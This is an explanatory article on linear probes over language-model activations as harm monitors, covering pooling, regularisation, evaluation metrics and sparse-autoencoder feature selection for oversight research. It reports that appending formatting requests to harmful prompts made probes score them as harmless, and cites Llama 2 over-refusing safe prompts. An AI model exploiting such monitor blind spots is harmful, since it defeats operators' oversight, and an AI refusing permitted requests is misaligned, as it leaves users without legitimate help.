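# Linear probes on model activations as detectors of harmful content: regularisation, feature selection and held-out evaluation

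## What an activation probe is and how its performance is measured

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, to score the text for some property. In AI safety, that property is often harmfulness. If a request for help with a cyberattack scores high, for instance, the operator can block the reply or send the exchange to a slower, more careful check. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off, and a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to fit one. Whether an operator can rely on a probe depends on how its builders chose the weights and which prompts they tested it on.

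Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer without changing the network.

Probes are appealing for monitoring mostly because they add little computation. A model already computes its activations to answer, so the probe itself is the only addition (Kramár, Engels et al., *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). For a model with 8 billion parameters, that means a few thousand extra multiplications per token, on top of roughly 8 billion. Using a second language model as the monitor takes far more computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al.) puts the added inference cost at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku screens the traffic of the larger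 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### From a prompt to an alarm

A language model given the question "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, splits it into about eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so after any layer each token has its own vector of activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 coordinates. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at "kill" cannot reflect "Python". The vector at the final question mark can carry information about the whole question.

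The builder picks one layer to record, typically by trying many and comparing them on a validation split, which is data set aside for such choices. The builder then pools the token vectors, because a prompt has many tokens but needs one score. The simplest method keeps only the last token's vector. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) averages the vectors of the last eight tokens, which cover nearly all of the Python question. Others average over the whole prompt. Because the probe is linear, scoring the averaged vector gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores.

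The mean can hide a short harmful passage in a long input. If ten tokens in a prompt of a thousand score 5 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.94. The maximum would be 5, but one stray token scoring 5 in a harmless text would give the same result. "Maximum" can refer to either of two operations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) takes the highest per-token score. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) takes the highest value of each activation coordinate across tokens, which produces a vector that may match no single token.

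Next the builder standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the training prompts. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which would otherwise dominate the sum. The builder uses the same means and standard deviations for every later prompt. For example, suppose there were three coordinates instead of 4,096. If the pooled vector for the Python question is (2.0, 0.5, −1.0), the training means are (1.0, 0.5, 0.0) and the standard deviations are (0.5, 1.0, 2.0), then the standardised vector x is (2.0, 0.0, −0.5).

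The probe's score is the dot product of x with a weight vector w, plus a constant b:

z = w·x + b

If w is (1.0, −0.3, 0.4) and b is −0.4, the score comes to 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.4. Logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, converts the score into an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful by means of the sigmoid function:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is 0.80. The last step compares the score with a threshold. At the default threshold, z = 0 (p = 0.5), the probe wrongly flags the Python question.

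To find w and b, the builder gathers n labelled prompts, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for benign, and minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

usually together with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting noise. Each prompt contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The Python question, benign but with p = 0.80, contributes 1.62 to the sum; a harmful prompt with the same score would contribute 0.22.

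Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio noted, so any local minimum is also a global one. Learned pooling removes that guarantee. In an attention probe, for example, training also sets how much each token counts in the average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) trains its attention probes from three random seeds and averages their scores.

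A score of 0.80 means an estimated 80% probability that a prompt is harmful only if harmful prompts are as common as in the training data, where they often make up half of the prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful and nothing else changes, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.4%.

### Raw coordinates and sparse-autoencoder features

The inputs so far were raw activation coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely represents anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero for any one token, then reconstructs the original vector from that list as closely as possible. Training it requires no harm labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude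 3 Sonnet and found interpretable features.

The probe's formula stays the same, with x now the list of feature values, but the builder can look up what a heavily weighted input stands for. In early experiments on prompts about biological weapons, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a feature that was active on instructions about academic formatting and pushed scores strongly towards "harmless" (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). The feature had nothing to do with harm, but the harmless prompts in their synthetic training data contained more such instructions. When they appended similar formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, the probe on raw activations and the probe on SAE features both scored almost all of the results as harmless. The drawback of SAE features is that there can be a million of them and only a modest set of labelled prompts, so the list of inputs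 has to be narrowed.

### Harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals

The labels in work on "harm detection" can mean that the user's request is harmful, that the model's reply is harmful, or that the model refused. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, refused to say where to buy a can of coke, although both the request and the reply were harmless. In *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of 250 safe prompts. Using its refusals as labels for harmful requests would have mislabelled more than a third of that set. *WildGuard* (2024), which presents an open moderation tool, treats all three as separate tasks because the harmfulness of a reply does not determine whether the model refused, since a model can comply with a dangerous request and still produce something useless.

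The model's activations also distinguish between whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the special tokens that follow it. At the first position, activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the second, activations clustered by whether the model refused. The researchers then asked the model whether harmless instructions could cause harm, while shifting the activations for those instructions. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at no.

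Llorente-Saguer reached a compatible result using models from which other people had already removed the refusal direction. Probes on the request worked almost exactly as well on these models as on the unmodified versions. The same experiments compared directions fitted to the maximum of the activations over the prompt's tokens with directions fitted to the activations at the last token of the formatted input. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart, although each still separated harmful from benign prompts well when applied to the other's activations. The choice of pooling can therefore change which signal the probe picks up.

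Kramár et al. and Cunningham et al. both built probes for the request alone. To detect a property of the reply, the builder pools activations over the reply. Bajwa and Poesio do this for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim. The reply's activations still contain information about the claim because it came earlier in the text.

### Where labels and prompts come from

Some labels come from people. Röttger and colleagues wrote safe prompts by hand and made small edits to turn them into unsafe ones, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". They labelled prompts by what a well-calibrated model should refuse, regardless of what actual models do. Other researchers generate the prompt and label together. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude models follow a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted content to write roughly 70,000 prompts, half of them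 attempts to get information on building biological weapons.

A third source of labels is a language model that grades existing text. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o rate each example from 1 to 10, discarded ratings from 4 to 7 along with low-confidence ones, and checked samples by hand. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but removes borderline cases, which occur in real traffic, so the results probably overstate every detector's performance somewhat.

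A handful of prompt sets turn up again and again:

- AdvBench holds 520 direct harmful instructions. All of them end in a full stop and Alpaca's mostly do not, so Llorente-Saguer strips final punctuation, which would otherwise separate the two sets almost perfectly.
- Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) is a chat model whose 52,000 training instructions, generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, now serve as ordinary benign requests.
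- XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe contrasts.
- *OR-Bench* (2024) uses an automated pipeline to produce prompts that tempt models into over-refusal, that is, refusing when a safe and helpful answer exists. Tsatsos takes from it 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but passed the benchmark's moderation, and 655 that its moderation judged toxic.
- ToxicChat, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), consists of real user queries to an open-source chatbot; *LLM360 K2* (2025) gives its size as 10,166 entries.
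- Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. A later and larger release has huge, irregular spikes in daily volume, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part from before September 2024.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a probe scores ten prompts, five harmful and five benign. The scores below are invented, and prompt C is the Python question.

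| Prompt | Label | Score z | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| B | harmful | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| C | benign | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| D | harmful | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| E | harmful | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| F | benign | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| G | benign | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| H | harmful | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| I | benign | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| J | benign | −3.0 | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0, the probe flags A to E. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts it flags, here four out of five, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts it flags, here one out of five, or 20%. A threshold of 2 removes the false positive but also misses the harmful prompts D and E, which lowers the TPR to 40%. A threshold of −1.5 flags every harmful prompt but also three of the five benign ones.

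AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, so it does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The table contains 25 such pairs. A and B each outscore all five benign prompts, D and E each outscore four, and H outscores two. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Random guessing would give 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 10 to all of them would not change the AUROC.

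There is a useful formula for the case where the harmful and the benign scores each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. Write d′ for the distance between the two means in units of that spread. The difference between one harmful and one benign score is then also Gaussian, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2 in the same units. As Tsatsos derives, the chance that this difference is positive is

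AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For d′ = 2 this gives Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

If the same probe is limited to an FPR of 1%, its threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. The harmful mean is only 2 standard deviations above the benign mean, so the TPR is Φ(2 − 2.33), or about 37%. To catch 90% of harmful prompts at that FPR, the probe would need an AUROC of about 0.995.

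Measured results also show that small differences in AUROC near the top of the scale can accompany large differences in TPR at a low FPR. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a direction on twelve small models. Their mean AUROCs were 0.975 and 0.982, but their TPRs at 1% FPR were 71% and 80%. The Gaussian formula predicts about 67% and 74%, which accounts for most of the gap. For ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters and an AUROC of 0.94, the formula predicts a TPR of about 44%, but the measured TPR was 30%. ShieldGemma had particular trouble with XSTest's safe prompts, which suggests that a group of benign prompts received high scores that the formula's equal-spread assumption doesn't account for.

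Low false-positive rates matter because harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, a probe with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report a version of AUROC that covers only FPRs between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% FPR, while the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. They judged the probe's rate too low for alarms that affect users directly, but workable for a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a model that uses more compute.

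## Theory of fitting: why a probe needs regularisation

Tsatsos fitted a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on the 450 prompts of XSTest. Each prompt gives 4,096 activation coordinates, so the probe has 4,096 weights and a constant to fit from 450 examples. A linear probe with that many weights can fit any labelling of the 450 prompts perfectly, even random labels, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that it detects harm. Many weight vectors fit the training labels equally well but classify new prompts differently, and regularisation is the builder's main control over which of them the fitting produces.

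### Why even random labels are separable

A linear probe's boundary is the set of points where z = 0. With two coordinates it is a line, with three a plane, and with more than three a hyperplane. Labels are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all harmful examples on one side and all benign ones on the other.

There are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square harmful or benign, and a straight line can separate the harmful corners from the benign ones in 14 of them. It fails only when diagonally opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ. If a third coordinate lifts one corner out of the square's plane, a plane can separate them in all 16.

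The general count goes by the name of Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. For N points in d dimensions and hyperplanes through the origin, the number of separable labellings is

D(N, d) = 2 Σₖ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

The constant b adds one dimension, so d = 3 for the square and D(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The formula requires points in general position, meaning any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

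Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a hyperplane that reproduces the existing labels can also pass through the new point, shifting it slightly either way gives that point either label, so one separable labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can take only one label. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so D(N, d−1) of the labellings split in two, and D(N+1, d) = D(N, d) + D(N, d−1). Applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

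When N is no larger than d, the sum contains every binomial coefficient, so D(N, d) = 2^N, the total number of possible labellings. For 450 prompts, this means that all of the roughly 3 × 10¹³⁵ labellings are separable.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, get to the same place with less machinery. If the 450 activation vectors are linearly independent, the 450 equations w·xᵢ = ±1 in 4,096 unknowns have a solution for any choice of signs. Different prompts will practically always give independent vectors. (Standardisation subtracts the training mean, which removes one dimension, but the constant b restores it.)

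More data helps only when there is a lot of it. Exactly half of all labellings are separable at N = 2d, which is 8,194 prompts for this probe. By Orhan's Gaussian approximation, that share falls from about 98.5% at 8,000 prompts to about 1.2% at 8,400.

In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both reproduce all the training labels classify it differently. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. So for any new prompt, one weight vector that fits all the training labels classifies it as harmful and another classifies it as benign. Even with ten times as many randomly labelled examples as dimensions, about one new point in nine is ambiguous by his formula.

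Cover's analysis leaves out that real categories tend to cluster and that training algorithms tend to place the boundary midway between the clusters. Probes depend on both. The choice of fitting method matters because harmful prompts do cluster to some extent in activation space. If they did not, no method could produce a working probe.

### What happens without a penalty

Let s be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one. The cross-entropy of one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = s·z is positive if the prompt lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Suppose w and b separate the training prompts, so that every m is positive. Doubling w and b doubles every m and so lowers every term of the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss ever closer to zero, but no finite weight vector makes it exactly zero.

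The smallest possible case has one benign prompt at x = −1, one harmful prompt at x = +1 and b = 0. The average loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows, from 0.31 at w = 1 to 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10, so no finite w minimises it.

A solver will return weights even when no finite best fit exists, but their size depends on when it stops. The documentation for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the standard Python tool for this job, gives default limits of 100 iterations and a tolerance of 0.0001. The newer documentation for version 1.10 restricts unpenalised fits to data whose columns are linearly independent, a condition that a table with 450 rows and 4,096 columns cannot meet.

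The length of w diverges, but its direction settles down. Each step of gradient descent moves w along

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

which is the sum of the training examples, each weighted by the probe's current error on it. Once the probe separates the data, the size of that error is roughly e^(−m). Compare an example with m = 5 and one with m = 10: the nearer one counts about 150 times as much. After w has doubled, the values are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. In the end only the examples closest to the boundary have any effect.

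Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin separator, the hyperplane whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. Support-vector machines compute this separator directly. After t steps, w is approximately ŵ ln t, where ŵ is a fixed vector in the maximum-margin direction. Since ln t is 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million, the weights only roughly double between those points. The error in direction shrinks equally slowly, as 1/ln t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the convergence to the maximum-margin separator as the classification counterpart of a result for linear regression, in which gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm.

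The result is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues stretched one coordinate of a toy dataset by a factor of 20 and trained a classifier with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight. After two million passes over the data, the classifier labelled every point correctly but had not reached the maximum-margin direction. A probe trained with Adam and no penalty therefore learns a different separator from one trained with plain gradient descent on the same prompts.

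For data that form two clusters, *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) bounds the error of the maximum-margin separator on new data. The bounds also apply to unpenalised logistic regression trained by gradient descent. However, wrong labels can distort the separator. Wu and colleagues note that in high dimensions, all training examples are often equally close to the separator. It then has to shift to keep a mislabelled prompt at that distance on the wrong side.

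### The L2, L1 and elastic-net penalties

In scikit-learn's form, a regularised probe minimises

J(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + P(w)/(C·n)

where C is the inverse strength of the penalty and P is one of these:

- L2: P(w) = ½ Σⱼ wⱼ²
- L1: P(w) = Σⱼ |wⱼ|
- elastic net: P(w) = r Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − r) Σⱼ wⱼ², with r between 0 and 1

With any of the three penalties, the best weights are finite, because beyond some size, larger weights add more to the penalty than they take off the loss. Scikit-learn uses L2 with C = 1 by default, so a probe is regularised even if its builder never considers it. Setting C to infinity turns regularisation off. Version 1.10 deprecates C in favour of alpha, which is 1/C, and the developers plan to remove C in version 1.14.

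Scikit-learn's default solver leaves the constant b out of the penalty. The older liblinear solver, which scikit-learn is phasing out, includes it, so two probes with the same C can differ slightly just because they were fitted with different solvers.

The L2 and L1 penalties differ most near zero. The slope of the L2 penalty is proportional to the weight, so the penalty has almost no effect on a weight that is already small, and few weights end up at exactly zero. The slope of the L1 penalty is the same size for small and large weights. A weight stays at exactly zero unless the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight, Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ, exceeds 1/C in absolute value. L1 therefore selects features during the fit, which is an alternative to choosing them beforehand.

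In the two-prompt case, setting the derivative to zero gives w(1 + e^w) = 2C for L2 and, when C is above 1, w = ln(2C − 1) for L1. When C is 1 or less, the L1 solution is w = 0.

| C | L2 weight | L2 probability at x = +1 | L1 weight | L1 probability at x = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.502 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 5.3 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 0.9996 | 9.9 | 0.99995 |

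At C = 1, an L1 penalty sets the only feature's weight to zero, even though that feature separates the two prompts perfectly. An elastic net with r = 0.5 keeps the feature, with a weight of about 0.5.

L1 and L2 also treat correlated features differently, and neighbouring activation coordinates or SAE features are often correlated. Suppose two features are identical and the probe needs a combined weight of 1. The L2 penalty, Σⱼ wⱼ², is 1 if one feature carries all the weight and ½ if they share it equally, so L2 spreads the weight. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases. When features are correlated but not identical, an L1 fit is likely to pick one of them more or less at random, while an elastic net is likely to keep both, according to scikit-learn's *Generalized Linear Models*. The SAE features that survive in an L1 probe may therefore be an incomplete explanation of what the model represents,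 because a feature with zero weight may be as informative as one that survived.

### What a given value of C depends on

The objective divides the penalty by n, so with C fixed, doubling the number of examples halves the penalty relative to the average loss. In the two-prompt case, 100 copies of each prompt with C = 1 give an L2 weight of 3.9, the same as one copy of each with C = 100.

With C fixed, the L2 penalty has less influence as the training set grows. This is defensible, because the penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance C on each weight, and a prior should count for less as evidence accumulates. But it complicates comparisons, since plotting performance against training-set size at C = 1 changes both the amount of data and the relative shrinkage. The same thing happens, less visibly, when a probe is trained on separate tokens instead of pooled prompts. The last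 eight tokens of 450 prompts make 3,600 training examples. To the extent that the eight tokens of a prompt resemble one another, C = 1 then acts like C = 8, even though the extra examples add little information.

The effect of C also depends on the units of the features. If the two prompts are at −10 and +10 instead of −1 and +1, and C is still 1, a weight of 0.39 produces a score of 3.9 at the harmful prompt. A weight that small adds very little to the penalty. Multiplying a feature by 10 has the same effect as multiplying C by 100 for that feature.

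Without standardisation, the penalty would barely constrain the weights on the few residual-stream coordinates with very large values, while holding back the weights on the other four thousand. Tsatsos had a related problem when comparing the direction from the mean activation on safe prompts to the mean on unsafe prompts in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the corresponding direction in models derived from it. On raw activations, the cosine between two such directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, because a handful of large coordinates dominated it. Tsatsos did not interpret those figures and relied on rescaled coordinates instead.

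Standardisation is also a choice, and it can encourage overfitting when features are sparse. If an SAE feature is active on only one of 450 training prompts, its standardised value on that prompt is about 21. A small weight on the feature, which adds little to the regularisation penalty, is then enough to fit that prompt, whatever the feature represents.

### Probabilities and rankings

The two-prompt probes at C = 1 and C = 100 rank any set of prompts identically, because one probe's score is a multiple of the other's. They therefore have the same AUROC and make the same decisions at the default threshold z = 0.

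The effect of a fixed cut-off on the probability depends on C. Suppose an operator blocks everything with p above 0.9, which requires a score above 2.2. At C = 1 the harmful training prompt gets 0.66 and passes, and the operator blocks only prompts beyond x = 3.3. At C = 100 the same prompt gets 0.98, and the operator blocks everything beyond x = 0.56. The operator can avoid this dependence by scoring a calibration set of benign prompts and setting the threshold so that a chosen share of them raises an alarm. Rescaling the scores then rescales the threshold by the same factor, so the same prompts are blocked.

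With thousands of features, C does more than rescale. It also turns the weight vector, and then the ranking changes as well.

### From the mean difference to the maximum margin

At the minimum of the L2 objective the gradient is zero, which gives

w = C Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

The weight vector is a sum of training examples, each multiplied by the probe's remaining error on it. The probe's behaviour at very small and very large C follows from this equation.

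As C goes to zero, w shrinks and every prompt gets nearly the same probability. Since the penalty leaves b alone, that probability is the share of harmful prompts in the training data, n₁/n. Each harmful prompt then has an error of n₀/n and each benign one an error of −n₁/n, where n₀ is the number of benign prompts. Summing them gives

w ≈ C (n₁n₀/n) (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activation vectors of the two classes. So a heavily regularised probe points from the average benign prompt to the average harmful one. Within a class, every prompt has the same say.

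As C grows, the errors on easy prompts vanish first, so the prompts nearest the boundary come to dominate the sum. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Rosset and colleagues that the direction approaches the maximum-margin separator as the penalty vanishes. Unpenalised gradient descent converges to the same direction. With an L1 penalty, the limit is instead the separator that maximises the margin relative to the sum of absolute weights.

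C therefore sets how much influence unusual prompts have. One mislabelled prompt among XSTest's 200 unsafe ones shifts the mean-difference direction very little, but near the maximum-margin end it can be one of the prompts that determine the boundary. However, the mean difference gives borderline prompts no extra weight, even though, if the labels are clean, they contain the most information about where the boundary should be.

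The mean difference has a further weakness, which is that it takes no account of how features vary together. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older method for the same task, does. It uses

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ here stands for the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.8. The class means differ by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second. The mean-difference probe uses the first feature alone and has an AUROC of 0.76. LDA gives the second feature a negative weight, −0.8 for every 1 on the first. That subtracts much of the variation the two features share, such as variation due to topic, and raises the AUROC to 0.88, although the second feature on its own says nothing about harm.

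If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the LDA direction is the best possible. But finding it requires estimating a covariance matrix Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates, and an estimate from 450 prompts is not invertible. The usual fix is to add a constant to the diagonal of Σ. As that constant grows, the LDA direction approaches the difference between the class means. Logistic regression with a moderate C is a similar compromise, because it makes some use of correlations between features without having to estimate all of them.

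### Early stopping

A builder can also regularise by stopping training early. When gradient descent starts at w = 0, every prompt initially has p = 0.5. If the inputs are standardised, the first step points exactly along the difference of class means, even if the classes differ in size. If training continues indefinitely, the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction. The number of steps therefore plays the same role as C.

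Wu and colleagues made the correspondence precise. They compared the weights after t gradient descent steps of size η with the weights that minimise the average loss plus 1/(ηt) times half the squared length of w. In scikit-learn, this penalty is C = ηt/n, so with 450 prompts and a step size of 0.01, 45,000 steps correspond to C = 1. The match is loose: for a small enough step size, the two weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. A probe trained for a few hundred steps at that step size of 0.01 is heavily regularised, even if its builder reports "no regularisation".

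Their main result assumes Gaussian inputs, at least as many dimensions as examples, and noisy labels, meaning labels that remain partly random even given the input. With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity and the probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount. For a broad class of such problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels also has an excess classification error that falls no faster than 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of examples, so halving this bound means raising n to the fourth power. Early stopping needs only polynomially many examples. This guarantee assumes the ideal stopping time, which depends on the unknown true weights, so in practice a builder has to estimate it on held-out data.

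Soudry and colleagues, by contrast, recommend using the validation error rate rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop training. In their image-recognition experiment, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Stopping when the loss began to rise would have given a worse classifier.

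The two results are compatible because the outcome depends on how noisy the labels are. Image labels of the kind Soudry and colleagues used are mostly unambiguous. Whether a request counts as harmful is often a matter of judgement, and a language model that grades thousands of prompts will get some wrong. Most harm probes are therefore closer to the setting of Wu and colleagues, which is a reason to prefer a real penalty or early stopping over running the fit to convergence.

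### Choosing C by cross-validation

The builder cannot derive the right value of C for a given set of activations from theory, so has to try several. Builders usually space the candidates by factors of ten, say from 0.0001 to 100, because small changes in C make little difference. With a single validation split, the builder fits one probe per candidate on the training data and keeps the value of C whose probe scores best on the validation data.

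When labelled prompts are scarce, cross-validation uses them more fully. The builder sets the test set aside and divides the rest into equal parts, or folds, for example five. For each candidate C, the builder fits the probe on four folds and scores it on the fifth, repeats this until each fold has been held out once, and averages the five scores. The builder then refits the probe on all five folds using the C with the best average. This final fit has 25% more examples than the fits that selected C, so the relative penalty is 20% weaker, which rarely matters. The builder scores the test set only after the final fit. The library class LogisticRegressionCV automates the search over C.

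Every step that learns from data must use only the four training folds, including calculating the means and standard deviations for standardisation and choosing features. Related prompts should also be kept in the same fold. If "How can I kill a Python process?" is in the training folds and a near-copy is in the validation fold, a probe that memorises its training prompts will score well on the validation fold, and the search will be biased towards too large a C.

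Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and the unsafe ones written to resemble them. Each group served as the test set in turn. Tsatsos chose the layer by cross-validating within the other seven groups, using the mean-difference direction as a quick substitute for the full probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer varied between 12 and 23 across folds, so such choices can be quite unstable with a few hundred prompts. Tsatsos kept the regularisation parameter C at its default of 1 throughout.

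A fixed split is enough when there is more data. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) divided 1,800 prompts, half from each class, into 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. They chose the regularisation, layer and threshold using only the training and validation prompts, and froze the probes before testing them on altered versions of the test prompts.

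The builder must also choose the metric that defines "scores best". For example, a harmful validation prompt at x = −0.5, on the benign side, has a cross-entropy of 0.88 under the two-prompt probe with C = 1 and 2.09 under the one with C = 100, although the two probes rank all prompts identically. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, so selecting by it tends to favour a smaller C, which suits an operator who will act on the probabilities. If the threshold will come from a calibration set, only the ranking matters, so AUROC, or the TPR at the FPR the operator can tolerate, is the better criterion.

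## Choosing features by effect size on a discovery split

An SAE may have 16,384 features or more, while a builder has perhaps a few hundred labelled prompts. The builder can use all the features in a penalised fit or make a short list first. A short list is easier to inspect and takes less compute. With 4,096 activation coordinates, computing 16,384 features takes about 67 million multiplications per token, while computing 50 takes about 200,000 if the SAE's design allows features to be computed separately. Builders often make the list by measuring how far apart harmful and benign prompts are on each feature and keeping the features with the largest gaps. But with thousands of features, some gaps will be large by chance, and a builder who chooses and tests features on the same prompts will not notice.

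### The procedure

Cohen's d expresses the gap in units of the feature's own spread:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

Here m₁ and m₀ are the feature's mean values on harmful and benign prompts, and s is the pooled standard deviation:

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

If a feature averages 3.0 on harmful prompts and 2.0 on benign ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each class, d is 0.5. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Multiplying the feature by ten leaves d unchanged, so features on different scales are comparable. The selection then runs as follows:

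1. On the discovery split, pool each feature over the tokens of each prompt and compute its d.
2. Rank the features by |d|, because a feature that is active mainly on benign prompts is as useful as one that is active mainly on harmful ones.
3. For several values of k, say 10, 20, 50 and 100, take the top k features and fit a regularised logistic regression to them on a separate training split.
4. Keep the k and C that score best on the validation split.
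5. Set the threshold on the calibration set and score the test set once.

The regression needs a separate training split because a noise feature selected by chance looks informative on the discovery prompts, and a regression fitted to those prompts would give it a substantial weight. On fresh prompts, the feature's d is near zero, and so is the weight the regression gives it, apart from sampling noise. The drawback is that each step has fewer prompts.

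For a feature with no relation to harm, d varies around zero with a standard error of about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), or √(2/n) with n prompts in each class. Dividing d by this standard error gives the usual t-statistic, so t = d√(n/2) when the classes are equal in size. Within one dataset, |d| and |t| therefore rank the features identically. The rankings can differ across datasets because t also depends on sample size, so a d of 0.2 corresponds to t = 1.4 with 100 prompts per class and t = 4.5 with 1,000.

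### What chance alone produces

Suppose 16,384 independent features are all noise, and the builder has 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The standard error of each effect size d is 0.14. A 5% significance test passes every feature with |d| above 0.28, which is about 819 of them. The largest |d| will be about 0.6, a medium effect by the usual convention, and the top 50 will average about 0.46.

Suppose the builder flips the sign of the features with negative d, so that all 50 point towards "harmful", and adds up their standardised values. The class means of this sum differ by 50 × 0.46 = 23. Because the features are independent, the sum's standard deviation within a class is √50 ≈ 7.1. The class means are therefore d′ = 3.25 standard deviations apart, and the Gaussian formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) gives 0.99. On new prompts the expected difference between the class means is zero, so the AUROC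 is 0.5.

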